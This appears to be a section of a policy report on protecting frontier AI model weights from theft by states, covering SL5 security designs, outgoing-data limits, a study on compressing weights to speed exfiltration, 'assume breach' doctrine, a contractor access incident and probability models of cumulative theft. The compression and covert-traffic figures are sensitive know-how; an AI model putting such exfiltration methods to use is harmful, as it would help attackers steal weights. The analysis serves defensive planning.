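RAND gave no date for SL5 but said some of the work might take years. It expected that developers would probably need help from the national security community to put every SL5 measure in place. The five-year figure comes from *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024), a talk by a former member of Anthropic's security team. Ladish read RAND's 2023 interim report as suggesting that some of the research and development might take that long. Ladish hoped the figure was too high and thought the problem needed no new fundamental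 science.

### Progress since 2024

The SL5 Task Force began work in March 2025 and had a draft design a year later. In that design, Thiergart and colleagues put the weights in "weight enclaves", sealed parts of a network with no outside connection. Training and all other work that needs direct access to the weights happens inside an enclave, which runs only code that staff have tested and signed. Hardware at the boundary limits how much data can leave, even if nobody notices an attempted theft. Most experiments run outside the enclaves, in the rest of the isolated network.

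Much of the design depends on things that don't exist yet. In the draft, the chips that run the model protect their memory even from the host computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the host's processor for this protection, and chip makers exclude physical attacks from their security promises. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such features take years to develop, so AI companies have to press chip makers for them early. They also doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. They have not yet set a numerical limit on outgoing data.

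Nevo's proposal for a national sprint, published by the think tank IFP, would have the US government pay for much of this work over two to three years. Nevo wants small pilot sites that run models but don't train them, followed by full-scale, government-owned data centers costing tens of billions of dollars. Hackers from US intelligence and the military would attack important AI systems every quarter, using secret software flaws, break-ins and insiders' credentials. These exercises would be the best available test of the strong claim, because no one can tell from a design alone how it would hold up against a state.

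Government standards are at an earlier stage. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, put the Task Force's SL5 design and a RAND standard for SL3 on the agenda of a July workshop. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft NIST study of threats and gaps in AI data centers, came out the same month. Secure hardware also still needs work. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth.

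None of these documents describes a working SL5 site. The SL5 Task Force expects (on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology) that on the default path SL5 will probably arrive after AI systems can automate AI research, when a state would most want the weights. The Task Force therefore supports the default claim but works on the assumption that the strong claim is false.

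### A narrow way out

The best technical reason to doubt the strong claim is that almost nobody needs direct access to the weights. Customers send text and get text back, and so do most of the developer's own researchers. RAND noted in 2024 that most uses don't require free access to read the full weights, and Brundage bases his case for defending them on this. Although a developer can't close every way into a large company, it can make everyone use the model through a few controlled connections and limit how much data passes through them.

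If an intruder can get 10 gigabytes a day past the boundary without anyone noticing, the 2-terabyte file takes

2,000 gigabytes ÷ 10 gigabytes per day = 200 days.

Copying the weights over an unrestricted connection would take hours. If a restricted connection stretches that to 200 days, the intruder has to stay hidden the whole time, and the developer may replace or move the model before the copy is complete.

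Brundage imagines a data center in which hardware at both ends of each cable passes only approved kinds of queries and answers, up to a daily limit. Several people would have to consent before the weights could be moved, and armed guards would protect the building. He wants theft to cost more than training an equivalent model, and says he has yet to see an argument that this is impossible. That leaves it to those who say theft is inevitable to prove their claim, but it doesn't show that such a data center would work. RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on output. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it.

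A limit on network traffic also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. The Task Force's design itself requires encrypted drives to be moved between enclaves when a transfer exceeds the limit. The developer therefore also has to control people, buildings and hardware suppliers. The strong claim is more plausible for theft by spies or break-ins, where top-tier states have their largest advantage, than for theft over the network.

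### How much compression helps a thief

A thief can shrink the file before sending it. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) report that they could make a model's weights 16 times smaller with little loss of ability. Earlier compression methods had to keep the model fast to run, whereas a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with some further training, for far less than training from scratch would cost. At that ratio, the 2-terabyte file shrinks to 125 gigabytes and takes about 12 days to send instead of 200.

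The ratio assumes the weights are stored at 16 bits each, as in the 2-terabyte example. If the developer already stores them at 8 bits, the thief gains half as much from compression. The headline figure is also slightly too high, since the underlying result used 1.15 bits per weight, a ratio of about 14. The table applies the measured compression levels to the 2-terabyte file. Scores are for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

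| Bits per weight | Reduction | Compressed file | Days at 10 GB a day | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | None | 2,000 GB | 200 | 56.5% (1.5-billion-weight model); 70.5% (7-billion) |
| 3.01 | 5.3 times | 376 GB | 38 | 65.5% (7-billion) |
| 2.03 | 7.9 times | 254 GB | 25 | 55.5% (1.5-billion) |
| 1.52 | 10.5 times | 190 GB | 19 | 48.5% (7-billion) |
| 1.15 | 13.9 times | 144 GB | 14 | 54.9% (1.5-billion) |
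| 0.1 | 160 times | 12.5 GB | About 1 | Not tested (70-billion) |

The smaller model lost little, but the larger one lost 5 points at a compression ratio of about 5 and 22 points at a ratio of about 10. Part of that loss may be because Brown and colleagues gave the larger model only a twentieth as much further training to repair it. They infer the ratio of 160 from how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-weight model matched the originals, and did not test whether the model still worked well. By the same measure, bigger models seem to compress more easily. A frontier model has far more weights than any of these, so the right ratio for it could be well above or below 14.

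A developer can respond by lowering the limit. To keep the 144-gigabyte copy from getting out within two years, even if nobody noticed the theft, the limit would have to be about 200 megabytes a day. That is roughly 33 million English words, or 33,000 for each of a thousand researchers. At the untested ratio of 160, the limit would fall to 17 megabytes a day, or about 3 million words, which would be tight for a company whose AI agents write code all day. Thiergart and colleagues suggest doing data-heavy work inside the enclave and sending out only the results. For models that a developer uses only in-house, compression therefore makes a limit on outgoing data more burdensome but doesn't defeat it.

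A public service can't set its limit that low. If 100 million people each receive ten pages of text a day, as Brown and colleagues assume, the service sends out 3 terabytes daily, more than the whole uncompressed file. An intruder could hide data in only a small part of that traffic. Under their assumptions, the intruder could send at most about 600 megabytes a day if the service produces only text, and about 31 gigabytes if each user also gets one image. Sending the 144-gigabyte compressed copy would take 240 days with text alone and about 5 with images, a greater time saving than compression provides.

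The thief's chances also depend heavily on how likely the developer is to notice. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1 percent chance of detection each day, which gives a 240-day theft a 79 percent chance of success (0.999²⁴⁰). With a 1 percent daily chance, the theft would succeed only 9 percent of the time. They point out that a server that only answers queries behaves predictably, so odd traffic should stand out, although normal variation in its workload could hide some of it. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring methods from ordinary corporate networks may not cope with the volume of data in AI systems.

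Brown and colleagues examine three changes to the weights as defenses and also recommend strict upload limits:

- Extra training can make the weights harder to compress, but it raised the thief's cost by only 3 to 10 percent.
- The developer can keep changing the form of the weights so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together, but the researchers found that an attacker could largely undo this.
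- A hidden watermark can record where and when a copy was taken. It is cheap and survived ordinary further training, though they did not test it against someone trying to remove it.

The study favors the watermark, which could help identify a stolen model and show which site had failed, but only after the theft, and it couldn't get the weights back. The study also assumes that the intruder has already reached unencrypted weights, and it leaves out hardware protections. It therefore shows that the last step of a theft may be easier than the file's size suggests, but it doesn't show how hard the earlier steps would be at SL5.

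### What isolation would do to research

Someone who accepts that such a defense is possible can still argue that it would hinder AI development too much. Under the Task Force's draft, researchers could not write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave, because every program would have to pass testing and be signed first. Enclaves at different sites could not connect to each other over a network, which might make it impossible to train one model across several data centers. Staff could not bring wireless devices into the secure areas, and only people with the highest clearance could enter unescorted, always in pairs.

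Restricting access also has drawbacks. Some of RAND's experts thought that a developer could not secure its weights unless it cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Brundage adds that dividing up information leaves fewer people who might spot the answer to a research problem. A good interface avoids some of these drawbacks by letting researchers use a model fully without being able to copy it. It helps less with work that changes the model or studies its internal computations.

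Vetting may be the hardest measure to adopt. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that American developers employ many foreign technical staff they could not replace, and that US security clearances take too long for the industry. She thought the strict separation of information typical of secret government programs would reduce productivity too much. Brundage likewise rejects clearances for everyone, because a developer that lost its foreign researchers might lose the lead it was trying to protect. The Task Force instead proposes five levels of private vetting. This would avoid much of the delay but might miss a spy whom a government check would catch.

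These are the judgments of experienced people, none of whom measured the slowdown. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, but said the estimate was rough. Even a moderate loss of speed could matter in a close race. A developer that is three months ahead and slows down by 20 percent takes 15 months to make 12 months' progress, and loses its lead. Brundage wrote in 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, and that a measure that halved a company's speed would be untenable.

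### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic changed its safety policy in February 2026 for a similar reason. The old version committed it to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to add protections while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its influence.

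Anthropic's policy now treats strong weight security mostly as a recommendation for the whole industry. It recommends protection roughly in line with SL4 once models can fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or once the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic itself promises "moonshot R&D for security", meaning ambitious research into ways to stop the best-resourced attackers. It also makes some commitments that apply only if competitors do the same. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause but did not lower any protection already in place. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the update, says the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere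 to similar ones, so the old commitment was less firm than it looked.

The change is good evidence for the cost claim's prediction. If a company that considers theft a catastrophic risk won't promise SL4 on its own, less worried companies are unlikely to pay for SL5. But the change is also evidence against the judgment that developers should not pay, since Anthropic recommends that all of them do. The recommendation may still be too weak for its purpose, which is to prevent catastrophic harm from theft even by groups backed by top-tier states. RAND designed SL4 to stop ordinary state operations, not top-priority ones.

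### Sharing the cost and protecting a few models

In response to the cost claim, Brundage argues that no company should have to pay alone and that few models need this protection. Governments could fund confidential computing and test it thoroughly. Companies could publish secure designs for others to copy, so that each doesn't have to solve the same problems. He expects costs to fall with practice, as they did for single sign-on, which lets people use one login for many services and made those services safer and easier to use. Nevo adds that developing the tools in advance doesn't slow AI work, because a developer can leave them unused until it has a model that needs them.

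Sharing the cost of designing security systems works well, but it does less to reduce the time staff lose to using them. A rule that two people must approve an action takes up their time no matter who paid for the design. Imposing the same requirement on every American developer would keep any of them from losing ground to the others, but they could still lose ground to a foreign rival that ignored it. Whether that matters depends on how far behind the rival is and how much it would gain from stealing the weights.

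Protecting only a few models leaves most customers and products unaffected, but the model most worth stealing may also be the one its developer's researchers most want to use. Thiergart and colleagues have such a model in mind, since their main example is a company close to fully automating its AI research. If AI agents do most of the experiments, fewer people need to enter the secure areas and the company depends less on selling access to that model. But every delay then holds up thousands of agents, so the burden of SL5 would depend largely on how much of the agents' work could run outside the enclaves.

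## "Assume breach" as a design rule and as a forecast

Putting the weights in a sealed enclave inside an already isolated network makes sense only if an intruder might get into the outer network. Security engineers plan for this with a rule called "assume breach", which means designing a system as if an intruder were already inside it. Outsiders may hear the rule as an admission that nobody can keep intruders out, and therefore as expert support for the view that states will steal the weights.

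### Where the rule comes from

Organizations traditionally defended a network at its perimeter. Anyone who got past the firewall and logged in, including an intruder, could reach a broad range of files and machines. *Zero Trust Architecture*, a NIST guide (Rose, Borchert et al., 2020), describes several origins of the alternative, zero trust. The US Defense Department worked on securing individual transactions instead of the perimeter. In 2004 a group called the Jericho Forum publicized the idea of relying less on a user's location in the network when deciding whether to trust them. John Kindervag of the research company Forrester later coined the name.

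The US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's secret networks and also spies on foreign ones, was applying the same idea by December 2010. Debora Plunkett, who ran the protective side, told a security forum that the agency had to "build our systems on the assumption that adversaries will get in", Fox News reported. WikiLeaks had just begun publishing US diplomatic cables, and officials suspected Chelsea Manning, an army private, of being the source. According to eWeek's *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, Manning could read the cables because the message system was open to anyone with physical access to the secure network. Manning already had that access, so a stronger perimeter would not have helped.

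In November 2014 Microsoft's *Red Teaming* disclosed a practice the company had followed for years. A "red team" of full-time staff attacks Microsoft's live cloud services, but not customer data, without warning the engineers who run them. A "blue team" has to notice the attack, work out how far it has spread and remove the attackers. Microsoft says it adopted the "assume breach" rule because intruders were getting into many other organizations "despite all attempts to prevent it", not because its own cloud had been breached.

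### What engineers do under the rule

Rose and colleagues compare the old approach to an airport. Passengers pass one checkpoint and then mix freely in the terminal, where everyone treats them as safe. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to whatever needs protection, which shrinks the area behind it. Each time someone asks for a file, software checks who is asking, from which device and in what circumstances, then grants or refuses access to that file alone.

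*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten controls on access to the company's weights, and they fit the "assume breach" rule closely. The table matches eight of them to the rule's main instructions.

| Instruction | What the engineer does | Anthropic's matching controls |
|---|---|---|
| Split the network | Divides it so that an intruder in one part can't move freely to the next | Network segmentation |
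| Give the least access needed | Lets each person and program reach only what the task requires | Two-person approval for access to weights; only approved programs can run |
| Check every request | Verifies the user, the device and the circumstances | Hardware security keys; device authorization; hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts; refusal of sensitive operations from unapproved locations |
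| Watch for intruders | Records activity and looks for anything unusual | Central monitoring that flags anomalies |
| Plan recovery | Rehearses removing an intruder and restoring the system | None listed |

The other two controls limit outgoing data and restrict where in the cloud staff can store files. Anthropic may well have recovery plans that it doesn't count as protections for weights, but recovery is the part of "assume breach" that helps least against weight theft. A company can restore damaged servers from backups and replace stolen passwords, but it can't make a thief give up copied weights, so it has to remove the intruder before the copy is complete.

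The rule is also less useful for a public service. Rose and colleagues intend their principles for an organization's own staff and partners, and exclude anonymous members of the public because the organization can't impose its internal policies on them. A developer whose model serves millions of anonymous users therefore needs other protections for that service.

### From the rule to a forecast

The mistaken argument has three steps:

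1. Experts tell engineers to assume that an intruder has already breached the network.
2. Therefore, experts believe that nobody can stop breaches.
3. Therefore, a state that wants the weights will get them.

Moving from the first step to the second treats a planning assumption as a probability estimate. People who handle guns learn to treat every gun as loaded, which doesn't mean they think most guns are. Similarly, Shinder (2016), in *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper*, recommends planning for a breach that "may have already taken place". An undated NSA paper gives advice for a network whose staff have already done their best to remove every known infection, but it still assumes that the network is compromised, "because of what is not known". That reason for caution would apply even if most such networks were clean.

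Whether the rule is worth following depends on costs as well as probabilities. Suppose an intrusion would cost a company $1 billion, and dividing up the network would halve the damage at a price of $10 million a year. The division saves $500 million if an intrusion happens, so it pays for itself once the yearly chance of one exceeds

$10 million ÷ $500 million = 2 percent.

An engineer who put the chance of a breach at 5 percent and one who put it at 95 percent would both recommend dividing the network, so you couldn't infer from their advice alone which of them expected a breach.

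Some experts also make the forecast. The zero trust model in NSA's *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) assumes that a breach "is inevitable or has likely already occurred", and Microsoft treats major security events "not as a matter of if, but when". NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) states the principle without calling a breach inevitable, but the second step is still at least partly true of what practitioners believe.

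The third step still doesn't follow, because an intruder somewhere in the network doesn't yet have the weights. The word "breach" makes this easy to miss. Rose and colleagues use it both for attackers getting in, when they "breach the perimeter", and for data getting out, when they describe an architecture "designed to prevent data breaches". Engineers assume the first in order to prevent the second. In its sentence about inevitability, the NSA also says that the security model "constantly limits access to only what is needed". Limiting what an intruder could reach would have little point if entry always led to the loss of everything valuable.

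The NSA illustrates the difference with an attacker who takes over an employee's device through a software flaw. On a traditional network, the attacker uses the employee's account to explore, gains more permissions and reaches "vast stores of data". On a zero trust network, the attacker can still pose as the employee, but can reach only what that employee's role and device allow. Monitoring software also looks for unusual behavior. The NSA accepts that some compromise has occurred, but expects zero trust to limit the damage and speed up detection.

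This is an illustration, not a test result, and its attacker is much weaker than a top-tier state. Rose and colleagues' list of threats to zero trust systems includes stolen credentials, insiders and subversion of the component that decides who gets access. A state with a thousand specialists could try all of these. The difference between entry and loss defeats the three-step argument, but it doesn't show that the steps between them are hard for such an attacker.

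### The "two kinds of company" slogan

A popular slogan makes the same argument by saying there are only two kinds of company, those that have been hacked and those that will be. *Revealed*, Alperovitch's August 2011 report for the security company McAfee, contains an early version. It divides the world's 2,000 largest firms into "those that know they've been compromised and those that don't yet know".

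The better-known wording comes from Robert Mueller, then director of the FBI, who used it at a security conference in March 2012. *FBI director* (Wohlsen, 2012) reports that Mueller was asking companies to help the FBI fight computer crime and trying to reassure those that feared bad publicity if they reported an attack. The line was partly reassuring because it put every company in the same position. Three months later, SiliconANGLE (2012) quoted another version from Alperovitch, who by then was at CrowdStrike, a security start-up with an obvious interest in the message.

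No evidence could count against either version. Mueller set no deadline, so a company that hasn't been hacked could still be hacked later. In Alperovitch's version, a company with no sign of an intruder has been hacked but doesn't know it yet. "Hacked" can also mean anything from one infected laptop to the loss of a company's most valuable file.

Alperovitch had evidence for the slogan, and some of it concerned theft as well as break-ins. McAfee had gained access to a server that one group of intruders used to control its victims' machines. From the server's logs, which began in mid-2006, McAfee identified 72 victims, including 13 defense contractors. Alperovitch also described wider theft over five or six years, in which intruders had taken petabytes (thousands of terabytes) of source code, design plans and government secrets.

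This is good evidence that determined intruders could take valuable data from many large organizations, but weaker evidence that they could take any one well-protected file. The logs recorded the group's victims, so they can't show how often it failed to get in. The report lists how long each intrusion lasted, but not what the intruders took from each victim or what they couldn't reach.

### What failing perimeters do show

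Practitioners adopted the rule because attackers kept getting past perimeter defenses, and the people who think theft is inevitable are right to take that seriously. The NSA wrote in 2021 that attackers, from criminals to states, penetrate these defenses "with regularity", and that dispersed networks challenge even the most skilled defenders. The NSA is well placed to judge because it also breaks into other countries' networks. Anyone defending a frontier developer should therefore expect a top-tier state to get into some part of its network.

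Intruders can also stay for a long time. The median intrusion on Alperovitch's list lasted seven months, and the longest lasted 28 months, on and off. Seven months is slightly more than the 200 days needed to copy a 2-terabyte file at 10 gigabytes a day. Most of those victims probably had much weaker monitoring than a frontier developer has now, but the figures show why a slow theft can still succeed.

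One expert at the 2010 forum did claim that intruders could take data as well as get in. Mike McConnell, a former head of the NSA and later US director of national intelligence, cited an outside inspection of major computer systems. He said it had found that some adversary had penetrated every system of consequence in a way that let it "bleed all the information at will". If that were true of a developer's systems today, the third step of the argument would be close to correct.

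McConnell was in a position to know, but by then he led the intelligence business of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton and had a commercial interest in the subject. He was also describing the networks of 2010, and the system that Manning used had almost no internal barriers. His remark is best read as evidence of what happens when an intruder meets little resistance after getting in. How far it applies to a frontier developer depends on how thoroughly that developer has followed the rule, which the NSA warns is hard to keep up. Administrators may tire of blocking access by default and always assuming that an attack is under way. If they slacken, the benefits shrink badly, and attackers who can sustain an operation for years can wait for that to happen.

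### The contractors who reached Mythos Preview

An April 2026 incident at Anthropic shows that a breach does not always lead to stolen weights. Vendors' contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a string of characters that a program sends with each request to prove it may use a model. The key worked for several models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from general release because of its hacking abilities (The Next Web, 2026).

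Fortune (2026), citing a Bloomberg story, reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks. One member worked for a contractor. Other hackers had taken information about Anthropic's past practices from Mercor, an AI training start-up, and the group used it to guess where to find the model. This is probably the same incident, since the month, the model and the route through a vendor all match. If so, a leak at one supplier helped people reach the model through another, and a state could combine small breaches in the same way.

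The key let the contractors query the model but not read its weights, and they didn't reach customer data or Anthropic's core network. Separating permission to use a model from permission to copy it therefore limited the damage, as the assume-breach rule intends.

Anthropic did much worse at noticing the problem. The route stayed open for several weeks, and the company learned of it from an outside tip, according to The Next Web. Its 90-minute response depended on that tip. The lapse shows that a frontier developer can miss unauthorized use of one of its most capable models. It doesn't show that a theft of weights would go unnoticed for as long, because monitoring may be much better around the weights than on a vendor's platform.

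The incident is little evidence of whether a state operation would have succeeded in stealing the weights. Nothing in the accounts suggests that the contractors tried to get them, so the barriers around the weights were not really tested. A foreign service with the same access would have looked for a way further in. In the meantime, it could also have used the model, which is part of what a state would want from the weights, but Anthropic could have ended that access by closing the route.

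## Whether small chances of theft add up to near certainty

The accumulation premise is that small chances of theft add up to a large one when a state can try many routes year after year. This premise is mostly arithmetic.

### Adding up the routes

Let pᵢ be the chance that route i leads to a theft in a given year. A route here means the whole path, from getting in to getting a complete copy out. The state fails only if every route fails. If the routes are independent, the chance of that is the product of their separate chances of failing, so

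P(at least one theft) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ).

If a state has ten independent routes to the weights, and each has a 2 percent chance of working in a given year, the chance that at least one works that year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. Over five years, the chance rises to 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. Cutting each route's chance to 0.2 percent a year lowers the five-year figure to about 10 percent.

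| Period | Ten routes at 2% a year each | Ten routes at 0.2% a year each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 18% | 2% |
| 18 months | 26% | 3% |
| 5 years | 64% | 9.5% |
| 20 years | 98% | 33% |

The cumulative chance of theft approaches 100 percent in both columns. It passes 90 percent after about 11 years in the first and about 115 years in the second, by which time the model will no longer be worth stealing.

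The four-in-five standard for the strong claim is whether a defense could hold the chance of theft below 20 percent over two years, and the two cases also fall on opposite sides of it. With ten independent routes, the defense would have to keep the chance of theft through each one below about 1.1 percent a year.

Ten is an invented number, like the rates, and many of RAND's 38 routes are only single steps. But RAND says that different kinds of attack can often act as "independent paths toward reaching the weights". Its example is a developer with otherwise comprehensive security that has left a less secure copy of the weights somewhere. So it is reasonable to add up some of the chances, but nobody knows how many complete and separate paths a well-defended developer leaves open.

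### Rates that nobody has measured

RAND's lowest score covers both 2 percent and 0.2 percent, so the scores can't show which is closer to the truth. *AI Security Priorities* gives no rate for insider theft either.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted the lack of a confirmed theft, and the same formula can be used to judge how much that tells us. Five frontier developers over three years make 15 developer-years. If each developer faced ten routes to theft a year, each with a 2 percent chance of success, the chance of no theft at all would be 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5 percent. At 0.2 percent per route, it would be 74 percent. The absence of thefts would therefore favor the lower rate by about 15 to 1, provided that top-tier states had been trying throughout and that every theft became public.

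Neither condition is safe to assume. If four out of five thefts stayed secret, the chance of no thefts becoming public would be 57 percent at the higher rate and 94 percent at the lower one. The absence of known thefts would then favor the lower rate by less than 2 to 1.

The nearest thing to a published insider rate comes from research on conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated how often a person who knows a secret gives it away, using three scandals that insiders exposed:

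- The NSA's PRISM surveillance program, with up to 30,000 people over six years, gave about 4 leaks per million people a year.
- The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated, gave almost the same rate, with up to 6,700 people over 25 years.
- Flawed forensic work at the FBI, with up to 500 people over six years, gave 245 per million, about 60 times as high.

Suppose 1,000 people had enough access to take a developer's weights, and each did so at one of these rates. Over five years, the union formula gives a 2 percent chance of theft at the lowest rate and a 71 percent chance at the highest. If the developer cut the number to 30 people, those chances would fall to 0.06 and 3.6 percent. Reducing access helps at either rate, but the rates are too far apart to support a forecast.

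Grimes's rates may also be the wrong ones to use. He used only secrets that came out, which overstates how often people leak, but he also counted everyone who might have known, including the NSA's entire staff, which understates it. One critic on PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) page called the values "completely unsupportable". And a whistleblower only has to talk, often for reasons of conscience, whereas someone stealing weights for a foreign state has to get an enormous file past the developer's controls.

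### How long other secrets last

Researchers have measured fairly well how long one kind of secret lasts. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied software flaws that a private group had found and kept to itself. They had usable dates for 127 exploits (programs that take advantage of such flaws) and recorded when outsiders discovered and disclosed the underlying flaws. Some flaws were still secret when the study ended, so they used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive a trial.

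The average life was 6.9 years. The risk of discovery looked roughly constant over time, or, in the terms of survival analysis, the flaws had a constant hazard rate. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Writing it as λ, the chance that the event has happened by time t is

P = 1 − e^(−λt).

With λ at 1/6.9 per year, this formula predicts that half the flaws will be public after 4.8 years and that a quarter will still be secret after 9.6. The observed figures were 5.07 and 9.53 years. The formula fit less well early on, when a quarter of the flaws became public within 1.51 years instead of the predicted 2.0. Many flaws therefore became public well before the average of almost seven years, and Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic that reliably predicted which ones would stay secret for long.

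These flaws differ from weights because a stranger can find the same flaw independently, whereas nobody can independently arrive at the same trillion trained numbers. The study is more relevant to the attacker's tools. In a typical year, outsiders found only about 5.7 percent of a stockpile of secret flaws, so a state that collects them can expect to keep most of them secret during an operation lasting years.

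Estimates for government secrets are much rougher. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon, guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average. It advised against counting on vital information to stay secret for more than a year. If the risk stays constant over time, a five-year average means an 18 percent chance of loss each year, the same as ten routes at 2 percent each.

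The match is a coincidence, but it shows the higher rate isn't absurd. The task force thought a determined adversary could usually learn an open society's secrets, given time. But it offered no data, and it counted a secret as lost if others discovered it independently. It also thought secrecy worked best for detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques, which resemble weights more than scientific discoveries do.

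More recently, Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* argued that many intelligence secrets that might once have lasted 25 years or more now come out much sooner. Its leading example is the 2015 breach of US personnel records covering 22 million people. A list of breaches can't show how often secrets are lost, because it leaves out the secrets that were kept. Even a steep decline might matter little for weights. If the half-life of a secret fell from 25 years to five, the chance of losing it within 18 months would rise from 4 percent to 19 percent.

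### Barriers that every route shares

The union formula assumes that the routes have nothing in common. Suppose instead that the ten routes at 2 percent lead only as far as the weights, and that the thief must then get the copy past a single exit control. If the control has a 5 percent chance of being defective for the whole five years, the chance of theft is

0.64 × 0.05 = 0.032, or about 3 percent.

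That is a twentieth of the original figure, and adding more routes could never raise it above 5 percent.

The obvious reply is that the attacker will try again. If each try has an independent 5 percent chance of beating the control, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40 percent after ten tries and 90 percent after 45. With unlimited tries, the control only delays the attacker, and the five-year chance of theft rises back toward 64 percent.

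Detection limits the number of tries. Let d be the chance that a failed try leads the developer to find and remove the intruder for good. An intruder who has reached the control then gets past it eventually with probability

0.05 ÷ [1 − 0.95 × (1 − d)].

If the developer catches one failed attempt in ten, the chance that a thief eventually gets past the barrier is 34 percent, and the overall chance of theft is about 22 percent. If it catches half of them, the figures fall to 9.5 percent and 6 percent. The same barrier can therefore be nearly useless or very effective, depending on how well the developer watches it. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them, which suggests a low detection rate. But a developer can watch one exit far more closely than every laptop in the company.

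Attackers also learn from failure. The standard formulas leave this out because they are "memoryless", the term *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* uses for the same kind of model, meaning that past failures don't change the chance of success next time. A skilled team might improve with each try. If its chance of beating the control doubled each time, from 5 percent to 10, 20 and 40 percent, it would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once in four tries, compared with 19 percent for a team that learned nothing and stayed at 5 percent. Defenders learn too, and may respond to a detected attempt by closing a route that the attacker hoped to use again.

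Shared causes make it less likely that at least one of several routes will work, but more likely that several barriers will fail together, so assuming independence overstates the first probability and understates the second. For example, two independent barriers that each fail 5 percent of the time both fail 0.25 percent of the time. If a common fault disables both 1 percent of the time, and each still fails 5 percent of the time overall, the chance that both fail rises to about 1.2 percent.

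### Not knowing the rate

Someone who can't choose between 2 percent and 0.2 percent might split the difference and use the average, 1.1 percent. Ten routes at that rate give a 42 percent chance of theft over five years. But an even chance of either rate gives

(64 + 9.5) ÷ 2 = 37 percent.

The average rate overstates the danger because a developer can lose a given model's secrecy only once. When the rate is high, much of the extra risk falls in years after a theft has happened. The error grows with time. Over twenty years, the average rate gives an 89 percent chance of theft, while the even mix gives 66 percent.

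This correction applies only if the uncertainty is about something the routes share, such as the skill of the security team. If each route independently had an even chance of carrying a 2 percent or a 0.2 percent risk, most developers would have some routes of each kind, and the five-year figure would return to 42 percent. The uncertainty is probably mostly shared, because the same people and systems guard all the routes. Forecasters who are confident that theft is nearly certain are therefore also confident that the rate is high, even if they haven't put a number on it.

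### Hazard rates that rise or fall

Security and attack methods both change, so a constant rate is only a convenient starting point. When the hazard rate varies, the chance that nobody has stolen the weights by time t is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds).

The integral adds up the hazard over the whole period. The chance of permanent safety is zero only if this total grows without limit. If the hazard falls fast enough, the total levels off and some chance remains. *The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) reached the same result for nuclear war. If the yearly chance of war falls by a constant factor, the eventual probability of war stays below 1, however high the chance was at the start. If the yearly chance doesn't fall, or if the reductions themselves shrink at a constant rate, the eventual probability goes to 1.

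The table starts each case at the hazard rate of ten routes at 2 percent, about 0.2 per year.

| Hazard rate over time | Theft within 18 months | Theft within 5 years | Theft ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every two years | 33% | 93% | 100% |
| Stays constant | 26% | 64% | 100% |
| Falls to a half after one year, a third after two, and so on | 17% | 30% | 100% |
| Halves every two years | 21% | 38% | 44% |

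Knowing that theft will eventually happen can tell us little about when. In the third row, theft is certain in the long run, but the chance that it has happened takes about 30 years to reach 50 percent and about 89,000 years to reach 90 percent.

The cumulative chance that a secret has leaked can level off but can't fall. Grimes's original paper mistakenly multiplied the elapsed time by the current rate, which produced curves on which this chance fell as the conspirators died. He replaced the formula with the integral of the rate over time in a *Correction* (2016). Richard Tol pointed out in the PLOS ONE comments on the original paper that survival models with changing probabilities had been in print since 1972.

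Whether the hazard for frontier weights is rising or falling is disputed. Anthropic expects attackers to gain faster than defenders, which would make the hazard rise, as in the first row of the table. A low starting hazard would then be only limited reassurance. Ten routes that each start at 0.2 percent a year would produce a 24 percent chance of theft over five years, compared with 9.5 percent if the hazard stayed constant. The SL5 Task Force's plans would bring the hazard down if they succeed. RAND warns that the feasibility of some attacks may change substantially.

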